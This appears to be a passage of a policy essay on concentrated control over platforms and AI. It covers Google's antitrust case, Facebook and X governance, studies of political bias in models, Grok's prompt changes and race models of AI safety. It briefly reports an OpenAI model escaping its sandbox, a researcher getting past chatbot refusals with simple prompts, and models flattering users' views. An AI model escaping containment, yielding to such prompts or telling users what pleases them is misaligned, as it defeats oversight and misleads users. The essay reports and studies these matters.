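Search has an indirect network effect because Google learns from the results each user clicks on and improves its results for everyone. Google received 80 per cent of American searches in 2009 and nearly 90 per cent in 2020, while Microsoft's Bing, in second place, received 6 per cent. Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of user data, and Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much. These figures come from the trial court's findings, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) cites.

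In 2020 the Justice Department and eleven states sued Google over contracts that paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make it the default search engine. These payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times all of Google's other search costs. About half of American searches went through the places that the contracts covered. In 2009 and 2012, Apple asked to be free to choose other defaults and still be paid, and Google refused. Users can change a default, but they rarely do and many don't know that it exists, so Google and Apple had settled which search engine most iPhone owners would use.

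In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in the text advertisements beside search results. He found that Google could raise advertising prices, often by 5 to 15 per cent at a time, without considering what competitors charged. Google has appealed, and MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* quotes the company's claim that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square" because Apple and Mozilla thought it served their users best. Mehta had partly allowed for this, since he held that Google's contracts contributed significantly to its dominance but did not hold that they were the only cause.

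In September 2025 Mehta refused the government's requests to make Google sell its Chrome browser and stop paying for default placement. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*, he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. Google must also supply them with search results and advertisements while they build their own systems. Mehta accepted that Google could still outbid everyone for the default, but feared that banning payments would hurt the companies that receive them. He was also more willing to allow payments because AI companies can better afford to compete for placement than older search engines could.

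More than two years after losing the case, Google can still pay to be the default search engine. The remedies took effect in February 2026, but MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reports that competitors were still waiting for the data in May because nobody had settled the licence terms or the privacy safeguards. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports that Mehta declined that month to suspend data sharing during the appeal, partly because the sharing was "still months away". By October, the two sides had asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

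American enforcers have failed in all three attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Courts can evidently find that an owner abused its position and still leave the owner in charge.

### When Facebook let its users vote

After users protested against its new terms of service in 2009, Facebook promised to treat user votes on its policies as binding if at least 30 per cent of active users took part. In June 2012 about 343,000 people voted on a new privacy policy, and 87 per cent preferred the old one. Turnout was below 0.04 per cent, so Facebook adopted the new policy anyway.

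That December Facebook asked users whether it should abolish the votes. Of the 668,872 people who took part, 88 per cent wanted to keep them. Facebook abolished them anyway. The result would have been binding only if about 300 million people had voted.

The low turnout doesn't prove that users were happy to let Facebook decide. Voting sensibly meant comparing long legal documents, all of which Facebook had written, for one vote among a billion. Facebook had also set the threshold. Acemoglu and Robinson thought it was hard to exclude people from politics once they had the vote, but they had in mind citizens with parties to defend them. Facebook's users had no such organisation, and the final vote lasted a week.

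Elon Musk held a less formal vote in December 2022, two months after he bought Twitter, now X, for $44 billion. He asked users whether he should step down as its head and promised to abide by the result. About 17.5 million people voted, and 57.5 per cent said yes. He hired a new chief executive the following year, but he still owned the company and stayed in charge of its product.

### Meta's new rules in 2025

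In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, would stop paying independent fact-checkers in the United States. Users would write notes on misleading posts instead, and Meta would display a note if people who usually disagreed found it helpful. Meta also lifted some restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender, and it stopped using software to search for less serious violations, relying on users to report them.

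Zuckerberg said that fact-checkers had been too politically biased and that Meta was removing too many harmless posts. Meta later reported that its mistakes in removing American posts had fallen by about half by the first quarter of 2025. Bullying and harassment rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07 per cent of what people viewed on Facebook to 0.07–0.08 per cent. Both figures come from Meta, and the second excludes posts that the new rules allow.

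The notes give users some influence over what others read, perhaps more than the old votes did. But Meta decides how the notes work and whether to keep them, and Zuckerberg held a majority of the shareholder votes, so no other investor could block the change. Politicians may have had more influence. Donald Trump, then president-elect, said "Probably" when a reporter asked whether Zuckerberg was responding to Trump's past threats.

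### X's feed and political opinions

Musk made much larger changes at X. He dismissed most of the staff, restored banned accounts and sold the blue ticks that had marked verified users. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that engineers had multiplied the ranking score of Musk's posts by 1,000 after one of his posts drew fewer views than one by President Biden.

A platform's ranking algorithm may influence far more people than any single post. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this in the summer of 2023 with 4,965 active American users. They randomly assigned each person to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one and paid them to use it for about seven weeks.

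About 1,200 of these people had been using the chronological feed before. Those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on current issues. For example, 25.2 per cent of them found the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who didn't switch. Across all the questions about policy and current news, the effect was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party didn't change.

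The algorithm made conservative posts about 20 per cent more likely to appear and liberal posts 3 per cent more likely, while it cut posts from news organisations by 58 per cent. People who switched to it also began to follow conservative activists. This may explain why switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on people who were already using it, since they could still see the accounts it had led them to. Gauthier and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the two groups differed in personality.

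The experiment is good evidence that a feed can shift opinions, but it doesn't show that the new owner caused the shift. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content years before Musk bought the company. They also ran the experiment a year before he endorsed Trump, and X can change its algorithm at any time without telling anyone.

### What made owners change their minds?

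Advertisers provide most of the platforms' money, but they have had mixed success in influencing how platforms are run. In 2017 several large companies stopped advertising on YouTube because their ads had appeared beside extremist videos, and YouTube tightened its rules on which videos could earn money. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook to protest against hate speech. Facebook made small concessions, but it had millions of other advertisers, and its revenue that quarter was 22 per cent higher than a year earlier. X depended more on big brands. In July 2023 Musk said its advertising revenue had fallen by about half, yet he told departing advertisers in crude terms to stay away, and X later sued some of them. An owner as rich as Musk can afford to ignore losses that would force most companies to give in.

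Users have had some success resisting owners' decisions when they could easily download a good alternative. In January 2021 WhatsApp told people to accept new privacy terms or lose access, and millions installed the rival apps Signal and Telegram. WhatsApp postponed its deadline by three months and then dropped the threat to cut people off, though it kept the new terms.

Companies and courts that could restrict access to a platform had more effect. Apple removed the social network Parler from its app store after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and let it back a few months later, after Parler agreed to stricter moderation. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X for defying its orders. Within six weeks X had suspended the accounts the court had named, paid its fines and appointed a legal representative. But this power doesn't necessarily serve users, because Apple is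 another private owner making rules for them, and a court can order a platform to remove legitimate speech.

The European Union has moved more slowly. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act over its blue ticks, its advertising archive and its treatment of researchers who wanted data. The fine did not concern which political posts X's algorithm promoted. The Digital Markets Act goes further in trying to open markets. In July 2026 the European Commission used it to order Google to share search data with competitors and open 11 Android features to them, according to The News International's *Google ordered to open search data to AI rivals under EU rules* (2026). Licensing begins in January 2027. The competitors must pass external audits, but Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* that nobody outside Google has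 to check the cost figures it supplies.

Meta created the Oversight Board as a check on its own decisions. The board began hearing cases in 2020 and can overrule the company on individual posts, and Meta has promised to comply. In May 2021 the board upheld Trump's suspension from Facebook but objected that Meta had set no time limit, and Meta changed the suspension to two years. The board's advice on general policy isn't binding. In April 2025 it criticised Meta for announcing the January changes hastily and without evidence that it had studied their effect on human rights, but it couldn't reverse them. The board also lacks the power that Anthropic's trust has to elect a majority of the company's directors.

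### Markets that reopened

Dominant platforms have lost their markets before. Google entered search when AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos were already well known. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) credits Google's early success to a better product. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had more than 90 per cent of browser use in the early 2000s, but Chrome overtook it in 2012. News Corporation bought the social network Myspace for $580 million in 2005 and sold it in 2011 for about $35 million, after most of its users had left for Facebook.

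TikTok later took attention from Facebook and Instagram without persuading whole groups of friends to move. It shows people videos by strangers, so a new user can enjoy it without knowing anyone there. In November 2025 a federal judge cited competition from TikTok and YouTube when he rejected the government's claim that Meta had a monopoly. The government's appeal was pending in August 2026, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*.

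These cases are evidence that a firm can lose a market that has tipped in its favour. They are less reassuring about owners' control over users, because users mostly exchanged one owner for another. When Chrome overtook Internet Explorer, for example, Google gained one of the defaults that later featured in the search case.

AI may now be reopening search to competition. Google searches in Apple's Safari browser fell in 2025 for the first time in 22 years, according to the campaign group Public Knowledge's *Google Wants To Hit Pause on Search Remedies*. The group also warns that Google's financial ties to Apple could help it lock up AI distribution as it did with search. Mehta tried to prevent this in his order by banning exclusive contracts for Google's Gemini app and making AI companies that plan to compete in search eligible for Google's data. Southern's (2026) *Google Must Share Anonymized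 Search Data With Rivals* reports that the European rules also cover chatbots that search the web.

### Are AI models easier to leave?

So far, network effects are weaker in AI than in social media, according to INET's *Neural Network Effects*, and anyone can put the same question to two models and keep the better answer. This makes AI closer to the case in the messaging example where only switching costs held users back and the owner had a margin of 1 point.

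The margin could grow as AI systems store more information about their users. An assistant that has two years of information about a user's work, health and family is hard to replace with one that has none. If this raised the switching cost in the example from 3 points to 6, the owner's margin would rise from 1 point to 4. The user could ask the assistant to write out the information it has stored and give this to a competitor, but she might not notice what was missing.

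Agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, make it harder to leave a provider because the user has to give each new agent access to her email, calendar and accounts. A business may also have tested its instructions on one model, trained staff to use it and connected it to internal records. Large customers can protect themselves by designing their software to work with several models, but few individuals can do this. Network effects could also grow stronger if one company's agents cooperated better with each other than with other companies' agents.

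Changes to an AI model may also be harder to detect than changes to a feed. Gauthier and colleagues could measure the influence of X's algorithm without X's help because users could choose a chronological feed instead. AI models have no equivalent setting, so if an owner changes a model's answers, as Musk's AI company has done with Grok, users have no neutral version to compare them with. Researchers can ask the same questions over time and across companies' models, but they can't easily do this when answers depend on what an assistant remembers about one person.

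## Do AI systems reflect the values of the people who control them?

A social network's owner influences which posts people see, but an AI company also trains the model that writes the answers its users see. The economist Maximilian Kasy thinks the main question about any AI system is who chose its objective. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (Kasy, 2026) restates the argument of his 2025 book, *The Means of Prediction*. Kasy defines AI as software that maximises something measurable, such as the time people spend on Facebook or the accuracy of a prediction about a job applicant.

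Kasy argues that when AI does harm, the software has usually done what its owner wanted, though people often blame a technical failure. If an employer uses AI to reject applicants who might join a union, better predictions help the employer and hurt the applicants, so engineers can't settle the conflict by improving the software. In practice, whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy chooses the AI's objective. Kasy calls these resources the means of prediction.

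In a review of the book, Autor (2026) raises the obvious objection that companies use the same resources to make breakfast cereal, and customers who dislike a cereal don't buy it. Autor finds an answer in Kasy's comparison with the enclosure of common land. People put their writing and pictures online for one another, and AI companies then used that work to train models that may replace the people who made it. Refusing to buy the product doesn't undo that use of their work. Autor also says that Kasy doesn't fully address whether his argument is about AI or about powerful companies in general.

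Kasy also understates technical failure. Owners can put their values into a model only to the extent that training works. When an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox in August 2026, it wasn't pursuing an objective that anyone at the company had chosen.

### Where the values come in

| Stage | What it settles | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | What the model knows and which views it meets most often | The developer's researchers, within the limits of what people have written |
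| Examples and ratings | Which answers count as good | Employees write the rules; contractors and other AI models apply them |
| Behaviour specification | What the model should do when its aims conflict | A small group of employees, with company leaders having the last word |
| System prompt | Standing instructions for every conversation | The developer, and businesses that build on the model |
| Access and price | Who can use the model, and for what | Managers, sometimes under pressure from governments |

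Kasy thinks owners' values enter a model most explicitly through people's ratings of its answers. The model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Developers then reward it for answers that people rate highly, and the company writes the rating criteria.

This second stage needs little data. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites research in which models learned to follow instructions from about 13,000 examples, or even 1,000. For one early OpenAI model, people then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Repeating these steps costs far less than training a model from scratch, so a company can change how a model handles politics from one release to the next.

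Somebody has to decide which political questions have a right answer, whose views deserve to be heard and when the model should decline to answer. But raters also use their own judgement, and developers increasingly let AI models do the rating. Timoneda points out that the company's written rules therefore affect the model's behaviour only indirectly.

### Who writes the specifications?

Amanda Askell, a philosopher who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, wrote most of Claude's constitution, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of it. Chris Olah and Jared Kaplan, two of the seven founders who now control the general shareholder vote, also contributed. Anthropic asked outside experts and several Claude models for comments. At OpenAI, Joanne Jang and the co-founder John Schulman helped create the first Model Spec in 2024, and a larger group of employees has revised it since.

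Both companies have experimented with asking the public how their AI should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, but it put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally well on language and maths, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias.

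In 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. It did not adopt the public's constitution as a whole.

In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers to contentious questions, then compared their preferences with its Model Spec. The participants mostly agreed with the spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI made some changes and declined others.

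These exercises gave the public more influence than Facebook's votes, since at least some wording changed. But the companies chose the participants and the questions, and neither company had promised to accept the results. The broad agreement OpenAI found is some evidence that its employees' values aren't eccentric, but it is weaker evidence about the hardest cases, where a majority of participants may have disagreed with a minority as strongly as with the company.

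### What do tests of models find?

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls with those of 60 groups of Americans. The typical gap between a model and the public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Models trained with human ratings gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and well-paid people.

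Questionnaires are an unreliable way to measure a model's values, because answers can change with the wording of a question or the order of the options. They also don't resemble how most people use chatbots. Timoneda cites a 2026 study in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, using prompts that did not mention opinions. They then showed each model its own description in a new conversation and asked how favourable it was to the person described. For example, a model might describe Edward Snowden, who leaked American surveillance secrets, and then rate that description as neutral. The researchers repeated this in up to six languages per model.

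Models from different parts of the world favoured different people. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong's opposition politicians, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Chinese, Soviet and North Korean leaders. Among American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to progressive figures and xAI's Grok was the least.

The paper's title is stronger than these results support. Buyl and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were ideologically similar to xAI's Grok, even though the people who run the three companies have different politics. They also say they didn't try to identify what caused the differences between models.

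Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, looked for the cause by comparing seven small models before and after the rating stage and other late training. They described disputes between two countries to the models, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China before the late training, but afterward the odds that it would side with China were about 18 to 1.

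Six of the seven models moved toward their developer's home country or region. Seven coin tosses would produce a split at least that lopsided one time in eight, so the count alone is weak evidence. The result becomes statistically significant when Bladon and Bent account for the size of each shift, but much of that significance depends on Qwen, the only model that ended up strongly favouring China. They tested only models small enough to run on one graphics card.

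*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) supports a different explanation. It tested nine models on 24 political issues and found that changing the language of the question changed the answers more than any other method it tried. The paper interprets this as evidence that some political bias comes from the training text. Both explanations can be right, since text can give a model several possible attitudes and later training can make one of them dominant.

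### One model, different users

Models with the same average score can behave very differently. One assistant might refuse every question about abortion, while another tells liberals that it should be legal and conservatives that it should be banned. On a scale from 0 to 10, with refusals scored as 5, both can average 5.

Timoneda avoided this problem by giving six systems 7,500 scripted conversations in which the user first revealed a randomly chosen political identity. When asked about abortion, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly always answered. On a scale where 10 means legal in all cases, its answers averaged 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones. Google's Gemma always refused to answer. Anthropic's Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time and refused almost all other users. Grok rarely answered, and its answers leaned conservative.

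All six systems readily agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, so they are able to take sides. This suggests that their restraint on abortion comes from how developers trained or instructed them. On climate change, five systems stayed close to the scientific consensus whenever they answered. Grok did too when it knew nothing about the user, averaging 9.6 out of 10, but it averaged 6.8 with strong sceptics.

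OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want their models to be politically neutral, but a model from each company treated liberals and conservatives differently. Either the companies don't mean quite what they say or, more plausibly, they haven't fully managed to train their models to be neutral.

### How Grok changed

Comparing different companies' models can't isolate an owner's influence, because the companies differ in too many other ways. Tracking changes to one company's model is a better test. Grok is a useful case because Elon Musk has commented publicly on its politics for years. After an early audit in 2023 found that Grok leaned left, he promised to make it more neutral.

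In February 2025 users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May Grok began answering unrelated questions with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often posted about. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and began publishing its prompts. Nobody outside the company can tell whether Musk had a part in either change.

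Musk's role is clearer in what happened next. In June he called one of Grok's answers about political violence "objectively false" and said he was working on it. In early July xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which Autor compares to the Wizard of Oz telling people to ignore the man behind the curtain. xAI withdrew the instruction and blamed a code change, which it said had made Grok imitate extremist posts on X.

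That month, users also noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. xAI then instructed the model not to base its answers on what Musk or the company believed.

The New York Times asked successive versions of Grok the same 41 political questions. By July 11, more than half of its answers had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. Grok also praised Hitler, which Musk presumably didn't want. So Musk could get the general direction he wanted but had much less control over the details.

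Timoneda later compared two releases using the same scripts. Grok 3's answers to strongly liberal users about abortion averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3's averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on how often the user had pressed for an answer. Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservatives. With refusals scored as 5, the overall average fell only from 5.1 to 4.7, so an ordinary test would have missed the change. The comparison wasn't part of his registered plan, and some of its averages are based on only a few answers. He stresses that nobody outside xAI can observe whether the change was deliberate.

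Musk's influence extends beyond politics. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to undress real people, including children, in photographs. Masnick and Bode describe in *grok* how Musk joined in by having Grok put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini, and later warned that people who used Grok illegally would "suffer consequences". Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January, and xAI restricted the feature.

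### Forced to pick a candidate

Before the 2026 midterm elections, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them not to hedge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 per cent. The two models picked the same candidate in fewer than one race in ten.

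Grok's choices fit Musk's politics, but GPT's choices are hard to explain by what OpenAI's leaders want. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to the network that backed the Republican in South Carolina's Senate race.

Much of Grok's preference may have come from its search results. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the results for 39 per cent of its answers, and posts from X in 41 per cent. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases when it had no web access. The researchers also noticed extra instructions, hidden from users, in some of Grok's requests. Someone who controls both a model and a social network can therefore influence the model's answers through the network, even without retraining.

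OpenAI objected that the test used its service for software developers and that ChatGPT behaves differently. The consumer apps refused to choose at first. But Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that study leader Tapan Parikh got around the refusals with simple prompts and received largely the same recommendations. Only 8 per cent of Americans say they use chatbots for election information, so the immediate effect on voters is probably small.

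### Could something else explain it?

Developers train on much of the same text, which could give their models similar opinions whoever owns them. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). The eighth, Grok, averaged −8, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Seven sets of owners are unlikely to have all wanted the same mild left-wing lean, so shared text, similar raters and similar ideas of a polite answer are better explanations. But these don't explain why Grok changed direction within a few weeks under the same company.

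AI systems may also reflect what their customers want. *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) reports that Brazilian researchers found that all 21 models they tested shifted towards the user's views. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so ordinary training can produce this shift without any political aim. Even Grok's conservatism could be partly commercial, if xAI expects its customers to be conservative. But a company that only wanted to please its users would presumably have let Grok keep agreeing with liberals.

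Law matters most in China, where generative AI has to uphold "core socialist values", so the attitudes of Chinese models may reflect the government's values more than those of the companies' owners. But the law leaves companies some choice. Buyl and colleagues found that Alibaba's model was friendlier to the United States and Europe than Baidu's, perhaps because Alibaba wants customers abroad.

### Values in the price

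A company's aims can also affect what it charges. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, model a company that is the only seller of an AI able to do a particular job. Its best price satisfies

(price − cost) / price = M / ε

Here ε measures how strongly customers cut back when the price rises, and M depends on the company's aims. M is 1 if the company wants only profit. It is lower if the company also values the benefit to everyone else, and it can exceed 1 if the company wants to protect workers from sudden losses of pay.

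Lehr and Restrepo simulated this for 525 American occupations, assuming that AI could do each job at half the cost of a worker. If a worker earns $20 an hour and the AI costs $10 an hour to run, a company that maximises profit would charge about $13.20 at launch. A company that would give up a dollar of profit to create two dollars of benefit for the economy would charge about $11.50. One that cared about both profit and stable pay would charge more than $13.20.

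Workers in this model must match the AI's price, so cheaper AI helps customers and hurts anyone still doing the job. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a socially minded company should usually price close to cost. Even a company made far more concerned about poorer people raised prices for AI that replaces low-paid workers by only about one percentage point. Low-paid workers often live in households that aren't poor, and many of the poorest households have no earnings to protect.

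Protecting jobs has more effect, but only for a while. As workers move to other occupations, the company that wanted to protect jobs ends up charging the same price as one that only wants profit. In this example, that price is $15 in the long run, while the company that values wider benefits charges $12.

These are simulated prices, and Lehr and Restrepo say they don't know what the people who run AI companies want. The model also gives the company a monopoly, whereas a seller with close competitors would have much less choice over its prices. But the model does show how a company could make a decision about income distribution that people normally expect a government to make. Outsiders would struggle to identify the company's motive, because a high price could reflect either greed or concern for workers.

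### When the Pentagon objected

In 2026 the US defence department directly challenged two of Anthropic's values. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025 and loosened some of its terms for national security work. But its contracts still barred customers from using Claude to run weapons that kill without human control or to conduct mass surveillance of Americans.

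In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to require that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused. On March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal from Pentagon systems within 180 days.

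The government had relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), this ruling also supports restrictions on defence contractors using Claude for Pentagon work.

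On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

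The appeals court let the Pentagon stop using Claude but didn't make Anthropic change its rules. Anthropic could also afford to refuse. At its third-quarter rate, it takes in $200 million in just over a day, though losing contractors' business could cost it much more. A smaller company that depended on the government might have given in.

People who fear autonomous weapons may be glad that Anthropic refused. Hegseth's position is that a private company shouldn't decide which lawful operations an elected government's armed forces can carry out. Whichever view is right, a few executives and officials settled the terms, and the Americans whom the surveillance clause was meant to protect had no part in the negotiation.

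### Influence and concentration

The Grok episodes are good evidence that the people who control a model can change how it treats political questions, sometimes within days and without most users knowing. There is much weaker evidence that they can give it exactly the values they want. None of this evidence establishes that control over AI's values is becoming more concentrated, and the fourth link of the argument depends on that claim.

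AI models can give similar answers even when control isn't concentrated, because separate companies can train on the same text. They can also give different answers when one company controls them all. That company could supply everybody with a model that agrees with each user about abortion while its owner decided everything else. Timoneda tested models from six developers on abortion and found four distinct patterns of behaviour, so no single owner's preferences yet prevail across the market.

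To measure concentration, researchers would have to track how many people can change widely used models over time and separate the effects of automation from other causes. Musk could change Grok in 2025 because he controlled xAI, not because automation had weakened anyone else. Similarly, a small group at Anthropic finished writing Claude's constitution ten months before the public offering that gave the founders their majority of the general vote.

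## Would more competition lead to better alignment choices?

If one company supplied most of the world's AI, its owners' values would shape the models nearly everyone used. With five suppliers, a user who disliked the values of one company's model could try another. But each company would also worry about falling behind, and might skip tests or train a model it can't yet contain to keep up.

### A race in which caution costs speed

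*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

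A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose μ is 1, e is 0.5, and no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. It also adds one point of disaster risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is half of the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five. With n teams, the gain and the cost balance when

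safety = μ / (e × n)

When two teams compete, both choose complete safety, but when five compete, each chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the winner causes a disaster 60 per cent of the time. Each extra team makes the others less likely to win, so they have less to lose by reducing safety.

The table gives the risk of disaster when e is 0.5. When μ is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the lowest capability to the highest. When μ is 5, that rise in capability helps five times as much as dropping every precaution.

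| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding more teams usually makes the race to develop AI more dangerous. The exception is when winning depends heavily on capability and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and with more teams in the race, the most capable one is less likely to be weak. Knowing more about rivals also often increases the danger, because a leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

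These results depend on the winner taking everything. In 2026 several developers sell similar AI systems, and a company that comes second can still earn a lot, so companies give up less by being careful. The theoretical model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and it counts every precaution as a delay, although some precautions make a product more reliable and easier to sell.

The model understates one risk of having many developers, because it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, any developer can have an accident. If five developers each had an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious accident every year, the chance of at least one accident in a given year would be almost 10 per cent.

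Enmity (e) matters as much as the number of teams. With five teams that don't know their own or each other's capability, and μ at 1, the risk is 80 per cent when e is 1 and zero when e is 0.2. Developers with similar aims have less reason to race, so developers with more varied aims may make the race worse even if they give users a better choice.

### How users can benefit from imperfect models

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that a user can do well even when none of the available models shares her goals, as long as some weighted average of the models' goals matches hers. In their example, a doctor consults several AI advisers, each owned by a different drug company. Each adviser promotes patients' health but also its owner's drugs. The biases cancel out in the average, so the doctor can get good advice even though she can't fully trust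 any one adviser.

Suppose a patient values long life and comfort equally and relies on AI models to compare three treatments. The table shows each treatment's score out of 10 for the patient and for three developers, who weight long life and comfort differently.

| Treatment | Long life | Comfort | Patient (50/50) | Developer at 80/20 | Developer at 70/30 | Developer at 20/80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
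| Aggressive | 10 | 2 | 6 | 8.4 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| Balanced | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Gentle | 2 | 10 | 6 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 8.4 |

If the only developers are at 80/20 and 20/80, she ends up with the balanced treatment. If she were about to choose the aggressive treatment, the 20/80 developer would gain by offering a model that told her about the balanced one. If she were about to choose the gentle treatment, the 80/20 developer would gain by doing the same.

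If the developers are at 80/20 and 70/30, both prefer the aggressive treatment to the balanced one, so neither gains by correcting her. Adding ten more developers between 70/30 and 80/20 wouldn't help her, but adding one at 20/80 would. The variety of developers therefore matters more than their number.

The match can be approximate. If the best weighted average differs from the user's values by at most ε, she loses at most 2ε compared with using a perfectly aligned model. In one version of the theory, she tests every model and then uses only the best, much as a business chooses a supplier.

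Having more developers can help if they all aim at the user's values and miss at random, because random errors cancel out. But this may take a great many developers. With ten possible actions and ten possible states of the world, Collina and colleagues' formula requires about 415 independent models to be 95 per cent sure that their average is within 0.1 of the user's values on a scale from 0 to 1. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and they probably share many errors because they train on much of the same text.

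Collina and colleagues also tested whether a weighted mix of AIs can closely match people's views. The best mix of nine language models fitted individual Americans' answers to opinion polls better than any single model did. In a test on film ratings, the best mix of 100 AI personas had an error more than 70 per cent lower than the best single persona's, but a simple average did worse than that persona. These results support the theory's condition that a good mix exists, but they don't establish that real developers would compete as the theory predicts, or that users would draw the right conclusions from what models tell them.

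Even if the theory holds, competition protects only the user. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack also benefits from a wider choice of suppliers. The decision about how much risk to accept affects many people who never chose a supplier.

### When do market rewards restrain an AI system?

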